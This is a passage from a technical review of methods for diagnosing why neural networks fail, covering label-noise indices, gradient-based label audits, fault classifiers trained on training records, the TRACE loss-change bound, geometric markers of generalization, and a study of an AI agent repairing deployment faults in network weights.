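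In the main experiment, Loftus replaced 0% to 100% of the MNIST labels with random ones, at 21 evenly spaced levels with three seeds each. Loftus then fitted a straight line to 20 of the levels, used it to predict test accuracy at the remaining level from the α of a middle layer, and repeated this for every level. The leave-one-out R² was 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best measure based on the size of the weights.

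A second experiment kept the labels correct and tested 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The R² for α fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights.

An index that responds to labels but not to settings would be very useful for diagnosis, but these results don't quite show that this index does so. Accuracy in the second experiment ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%, so there was little variation to predict. Loftus also reports a negative result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%, so the narrow range probably doesn't fully explain the second experiment's result.

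The larger problem is that the settings might change α even when R² is low, because a low R² means only that α does not follow accuracy when the settings change. For example, if a lower learning rate raised α from 2 to 3 (invented numbers) without changing accuracy, a developer who saw an α of 3 could wrongly blame the labels. Checking for this would require networks that vary in both label noise and settings.

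The evidence from larger networks is also more limited. Loftus used only six noise levels for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and reports the layer and statistic that worked best. In the ResNet-18, the best statistic was the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the layer uses, rather than α.

Loftus also built a label-noise detector by training networks on CIFAR-10 with five known levels of random label noise. For networks trained on CIFAR-10N, a version labeled by human annotators, the detector's estimate of the share of wrong labels was off by about 3 percentage points when the true share was 9% and by about 9 points when it was 40%. It underestimated heavy noise, probably because people confuse similar classes, whereas the errors in the calibration labels were random. Someone who has only downloaded a network cannot calibrate the detector, because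 calibration requires training similar networks with known shares of wrong labels.

### Checking individual labels

A developer who has the training images can look for the wrong labels themselves. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, do this with the gradient for each image, which shows how training on that image would change each weight. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, the loss and the gradient are both small, so their size no longer gives the mistake away. The pattern of the gradient still can. Li and colleagues measure it as

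q = |g| / (sum of the entries of |g|)

where g is the list of gradient values for some of the later layers. They compare q with the average pattern for each class. A cat labelled "dog" produces the internal activity of a cat but the error signal of a dog, so its pattern fits neither class well. The method tries the closest other class as the label and flags the image if the fit improves.

Li and colleagues tested this method on networks that had memorised at least 99% of their wrong labels. In the noisiest CIFAR-10N label set, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. The method flagged 61% to 72% of these, depending on the network, and 97% to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

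Li and colleagues then retrained the networks without the flagged images. Accuracy rose in all 22 combinations of noisy dataset and network, by an average of 11.6 points, while removing the same number of images at random changed it by less than two points. This is stronger evidence about cause than the tail index, because they changed the suspected fault and measured the result. But it concerns only one fault. If a network had both wrong labels and a poor learning rate, it would improve after the audit, and its developer might never suspect the learning rate.

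### Training records from faulty programs

Some debugging tools use a record of the whole training run, such as the loss, accuracy and gradients after each epoch, instead of the network's final weights. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested whether a tool can use such records to identify what is wrong with a program it has never encountered.

Jahan took 38 neural-network programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and automatically introduced faults such as a wrong loss function or a poor learning rate. The resulting collection, DynFault, has 5,542 training runs. In the main test, a simple classifier assigned each run to one of four fault categories (layers, hyperparameters, loss function and optimization), using the average and trend of each measurement over the first five epochs. Jahan scored it by balanced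 accuracy, the share of each category's runs that it classified correctly, averaged over the four categories.

| Runs in the test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| From programs also used to train the classifier | 0.469 |
| From unseen programs | 0.279 |
| Expected from guessing | 0.25 |

The 95% confidence interval for unseen programs runs from 0.232 to 0.319, so the classifier may have done no better than guessing.

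A label-permutation control helps explain the higher score on familiar programs. Jahan shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, which keeps each program's count of each fault the same but breaks the link between a run's record and its fault. If 90% of program A's runs have layer faults and 90% of program B's have loss-function faults, a classifier that recognises the program can still guess most of the shuffled labels, even if it has learned nothing about faults.

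On a six-category version of the task, where guessing scores 0.17, balanced accuracy was 0.47 with the true labels and 0.41 with shuffled ones. About 80% of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained when the labels carried no information about individual runs. In another check, the same measurements identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance.

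More powerful classifiers had the same problem. Jahan re-tested two published methods, DeepFD and DEFault, and their balanced accuracy fell from above 0.65 on familiar programs to 0.32 on unseen ones. MD tree may also have benefited from familiar test cases, since its main tests used the same architecture and image collection as its example networks.

Symptoms were easier to recognise than causes. The loss exploded in 219 runs, and in 211 of them this happened in the first recorded epoch. A classifier could detect such runs in unseen programs with an AUC of 0.918, or 0.977 when it also used measurements of the loss landscape's curvature. The confidence intervals overlap, so the benefit of adding curvature is uncertain. An exploding loss is a useful warning, but several different faults could cause it.

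Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, describes a larger collection of 14,227 runs from 59 programs, including 4,382 runs without an introduced fault. The faults fall into seven categories. Jahan grouped the runs by program, so every test run came from an unseen one, and used the complete training record instead of the first five epochs. The best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.465, where guessing would give 0.14. F1, which combines how many faults of a type the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that type, varied widely:

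| Fault category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.700 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.523 |
| Loss function | 0.520 |
| Regularization | 0.462 |
| Layers | 0.384 |
| Optimization | 0.075 |
| Activation function | 0.000 |

These results suggest that some information about faults carries over to new programs. Part of it may be easy to find, because runs with the wrong loss function settle at a different numerical level. However, the same kind of classifier could barely separate faulty runs from correct ones (balanced accuracy 0.568, where guessing gives 0.5). This is a serious weakness for a developer who does not yet know whether the program has a fault.

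Neither DynFault nor Deep4ge can be used to test whether data faults can be told from training faults by their training records. The faults introduced in DynFault involve code and configuration, and Jahan deliberately left changes to the training data out of Deep4ge. A classifier trained on either collection would have to assign a program whose training data has rare classes or wrong labels to one of the existing categories.

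Data faults occur in real programs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts faults from several earlier collections and places 19 faults from one of them, CleanML, under training data quality. Another collection includes a program with both wrong training labels and a wrong layer. A method that allows only one diagnosis per program would miss one of the two.

### Separating shift from a change of network

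Accuracy can change when a developer replaces a working network with a new one. For example, a hospital might replace a network trained on images from its old scanner with one trained on images from a new scanner, while still using the old scanner for many patients. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the possible reasons for the change in loss on the original kind of image.

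Let Q be the old network and Q′ the new one, and let P and P′ be the distributions of old and new images. R(P, Q) is the expected loss of Q on images from P, and R̂(Q) is its average loss on its own training images. TRACE starts from the inequality

|R(P, Q′) − R(P, Q)| ≤ G + G′ + D + C

with these four terms:

| Term | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| G | \|R(P, Q) − R̂(Q)\| | How much worse or better the old network does on new examples from P than in training |
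| G′ | \|R(P′, Q′) − R̂(Q′)\| | The same gap for the new network on P′ |
| D | \|R̂(Q) − R̂(Q′)\| | The difference between the two training losses |
| C | \|R(P′, Q′) − R(P, Q′)\| | The effect of the shift on the new network |

The inequality comes from splitting the change from R(P, Q) to R(P, Q′) into four steps, through the two training losses and R(P′, Q′). The sizes of the four steps add up to at least the size of the overall change.

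D still combines the effect of changing the training images with the effect of changing the network, so Anjidani and colleagues split it again. They first compare the old network's loss on the old and new training images, then compare both networks on the new images. The second comparison gives the model-change term, which they estimate from the average distance between the two networks' outputs.

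To estimate the effects of the shift, they multiply the sensitivity of each network's loss to small changes in an image by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new images. This distance is the smallest average distance the old images would have to move for their distribution to match that of the new ones. They measure it between the images' features, because distances between raw pixels reflect little of what the images show.

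In one vision test, Anjidani and colleagues started with a network trained on photographs from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. They fine-tuned 20 possible replacements on sketches and asked which would harm performance on photographs too much. A score based on model change and covariate shift had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the actual harm. At one harm threshold, the score perfectly separated the harmful replacements from the safe ones (AUC 1.000).

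TRACE had only a small advantage in this test over a simple baseline that used the networks' confidence and had an AUC of 0.980. The 20 networks give at most 100 pairs of one harmful and one safe replacement, so TRACE ranked at most about two more pairs correctly than the baseline.

### Why terms in a bound are not shares

The largest term in the TRACE bound is not always the main cause of the change, and the invented losses below show why.

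| Step | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old network on the original distribution | 0.20 | |
| Old network on its training images | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| New network on its training images | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| New network on the shifted distribution | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| New network on the original distribution | 0.22 | −0.13 |

The loss rises by only 0.02, but the bound is 0.38 because it adds the sizes of all four changes. The largest is the last step, the covariate-shift term, at 0.13, even though the loss falls at that step. Shapley values are arbitrary, but they add up to the actual change in loss.

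The estimates move further from the actual loss because they replace some of these differences with worst-case limits. For example, the model-change estimate counts every difference between the two networks' outputs, including those that make the new network more accurate. The relative sizes of the terms also depend on how one scales distances between features, so a statement such as "60% of the bound comes from shift" would partly reflect that choice.

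In a second DomainNet experiment, Anjidani and colleagues took a network trained on photographs, fine-tuned it on paintings, and compared two rules for choosing which paintings to label. After 250 labels, the model-change measure was 66.56 under the first rule and 44.68 under the second. They treat the larger figure as a warning of instability, but the loss on photographs changed less under the first rule (4.48 against 5.11). Under that rule, the measure did rise with the loss as the number of labels grew, so it may be more useful for following one procedure than for comparing two.

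Even an exact model-change term would not isolate the effect of the training settings, because the new network learned from different images and its outputs would differ from the old network's even with the same settings. TRACE also assumes pure covariate shift and offers no guarantee when class frequencies or the meaning of the labels change.

### Forecasting failure without finding its cause

Other tools aim to predict which networks will do badly on unfamiliar data without first testing them on it. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look at the features that a network passes to its final layer. The features of all the images in one class form a cloud of points. One measure of how many directions a cloud fills is the participation ratio:

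participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

where λ₁ to λ_N are the variances of the cloud along its main directions. A cloud that spreads equally in four directions has a ratio of 4, and one that spreads in a single direction has a ratio of 1. Chou and colleagues also use a related measure, effective dimension, that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

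Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various architectures, optimizers, learning rates and weight decays. All had at least 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. To see how well the features worked for new classes, they froze the features and trained a new final layer on CIFAR-100. Networks whose class clouds filled fewer directions tended to do worse, and the number of directions predicted CIFAR-100 results much better than CIFAR-10 test accuracy did.

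A similar rule helped with published ImageNet networks. For each of several architectures, Chou and colleagues compared two sets of weights trained with different recipes. In 92 of 126 cases, effective dimension and a second geometric measure correctly predicted which set would do better on another dataset.

The result does not extend to corrupted images. On sets such as CIFAR-10-C, where the classes stay the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. This is roughly what one would expect from the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

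In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) predict the drop in OOD accuracy from the weights alone. They studied 116 networks for images, text, proteins and other kinds of data. Across all the networks, the average correlation between a spectral statistic and the drop was only 0.245 in absolute value. It rose to 0.824 when they divided the networks into 15 groups by architecture and pretraining method and chose a statistic for each group.

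The same statistic can be linked to opposite outcomes in different groups of networks. Stable rank measures how evenly a layer's weights spread over different directions. A higher average stable rank went with a larger drop in performance among one group of text networks (correlation 0.81) but a smaller drop among one group of protein networks (−0.89). A developer who applied the rule for one group to the other would choose the less robust networks.

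The evidence for image networks is limited because each group has only five to eight networks. With five networks, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about 13% of the time, and choosing the best of several statistics makes such a result more likely. In three of the five image groups, the number of weights predicted robustness at least as well as the chosen statistic.

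Even a measure that predicts robustness well does not show what causes it. Larger networks might be more robust for reasons unrelated to their spectra, in which case changing the spectrum would not help. Chou and colleagues compare their measures to medical markers such as cholesterol and leave the causes to future work. A low effective dimension might be a warning about a network, but it does not show whether the developer should change the weight decay, the learning rate or the training images.

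As an intervention on text networks, Bae and colleagues kept only the 64 strongest directions in the features. This reduced the drop in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 24% while retaining 87.5% of in-distribution (ID) accuracy. But the drop can shrink just because ID accuracy falls. For example, if a network had 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy, changes of those sizes would lower its ID accuracy to 70% and shrink the drop from 20 points to 15.2, so its OOD accuracy would fall to 54.8%.

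Bae and colleagues also repaired selected layers directly, which reduced the drop in two networks whose features they had measured. In both networks, however, the features became less concentrated, while their theory links a smaller drop to more concentrated features. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the repair works through the property their statistics are meant to capture.

### Faults introduced after training

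A network can also fail when neither its training data nor its training settings are at fault. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, study faults that arise when someone moves a trained network into a new system. (This Li is not the lead researcher of the label audit.) They planted three kinds:

| Kind of fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The software swaps the red and blue channels, inverts the colours or rotates the image |
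| Conversion | The software stores the weights in the wrong order or resets a layer's stored statistics |
| Output convention | The software shifts the list of class names by one place |

A preprocessing fault is easy to mistake for distribution shift. Swapping the red and blue channels, for example, fits the definition of covariate shift, but the fix may be a single line of code, and collecting new photographs would waste effort.

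Li and colleagues gave the diagnosis to an AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could read the weights, run the network up to 50 times on batches of images and propose changes to the weights. It had no copy of the original network and, except in the first round, did not know whether there was a fault. The tests covered image classification, outlining objects and detecting objects. The researchers scored each repair by

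recovery = (score after repair − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

and counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as a success. If a fault lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%, for example, the repair had to bring it back to at least 74%.

Across 162 faulty networks, the agent diagnosed 124 correctly and repaired 123. It made no changes to any of the 21 networks without a fault. The repairs depended heavily on the diagnosis:

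| Diagnosis | Networks | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

This connection is close partly because nearly all the faults that Li and colleagues chose have an exact or almost exact inverse. Someone who identifies swapped colours or a shifted class list therefore also knows how to correct it. By contrast, someone who learns that a network's training set had too few images of frogs still lacks the missing images.

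The agent repaired 41 of 42 classifiers when it knew that a fault existed. In a later round, where it did not know this and the faults were often smaller or came in pairs, it repaired 14 of 24. It completely missed the fault in four of the 24, all vision transformers that had lost only 1.4 to 2.6 points of accuracy.

Missing reference values were a likely reason. The ResNet-50 in the study stores the mean and variance of each layer's activity from training. The agent could therefore compare these with the values for the new images:

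deviation of a layer = median over its channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|

and look for the first layer where the deviation became unusually large. The vision transformer stores no such values. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the transformer cases with and without reference values from the original network. With them, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty networks and missed no faults. Without them, it repaired four and missed four.

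Pairs of faults were harder to diagnose. After repairing the larger fault, the agent often attributed the remaining loss to noise or to the data. For one pair, it failed to find the smaller fault in the vision transformer in all nine attempts. A developer who fixes a serious data problem could likewise overlook a poor training setting, or the reverse.

An ordinary program can diagnose some faults without an agent. After the main tests, Li and colleagues wrote one that checked for the faults they knew about by then. On the outlining and detection tasks, it repaired 30 of 48 faulty networks, while the agent repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 networks and the program repaired four. The researchers had chosen these types because the program did not cover them, so the comparison shows that the agent could diagnose faults without a prepared list, but it does not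 rule out that another program could too.

The study also suggests how much the wrong remedy can reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights on a small set of labelled images is a common response to distribution shift. When Li and colleagues did this to classifiers that had no fault, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 13 points.

They did not test whether the agent could tell a deployment fault from a real shift or from poor training. Real fog would presumably also change the activity in a network's layers, so a large deviation alone would not show whether the software or the weather caused it.

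If the original system is still available, a developer can often check whether moving the model caused the failure, without using an agent, by running the same raw image files through both systems. Different outputs point to the preprocessing, the conversion or the way the new system reads the results. If the outputs match, the move did not cause the failure, and the developer can look for the cause in the data and the training.
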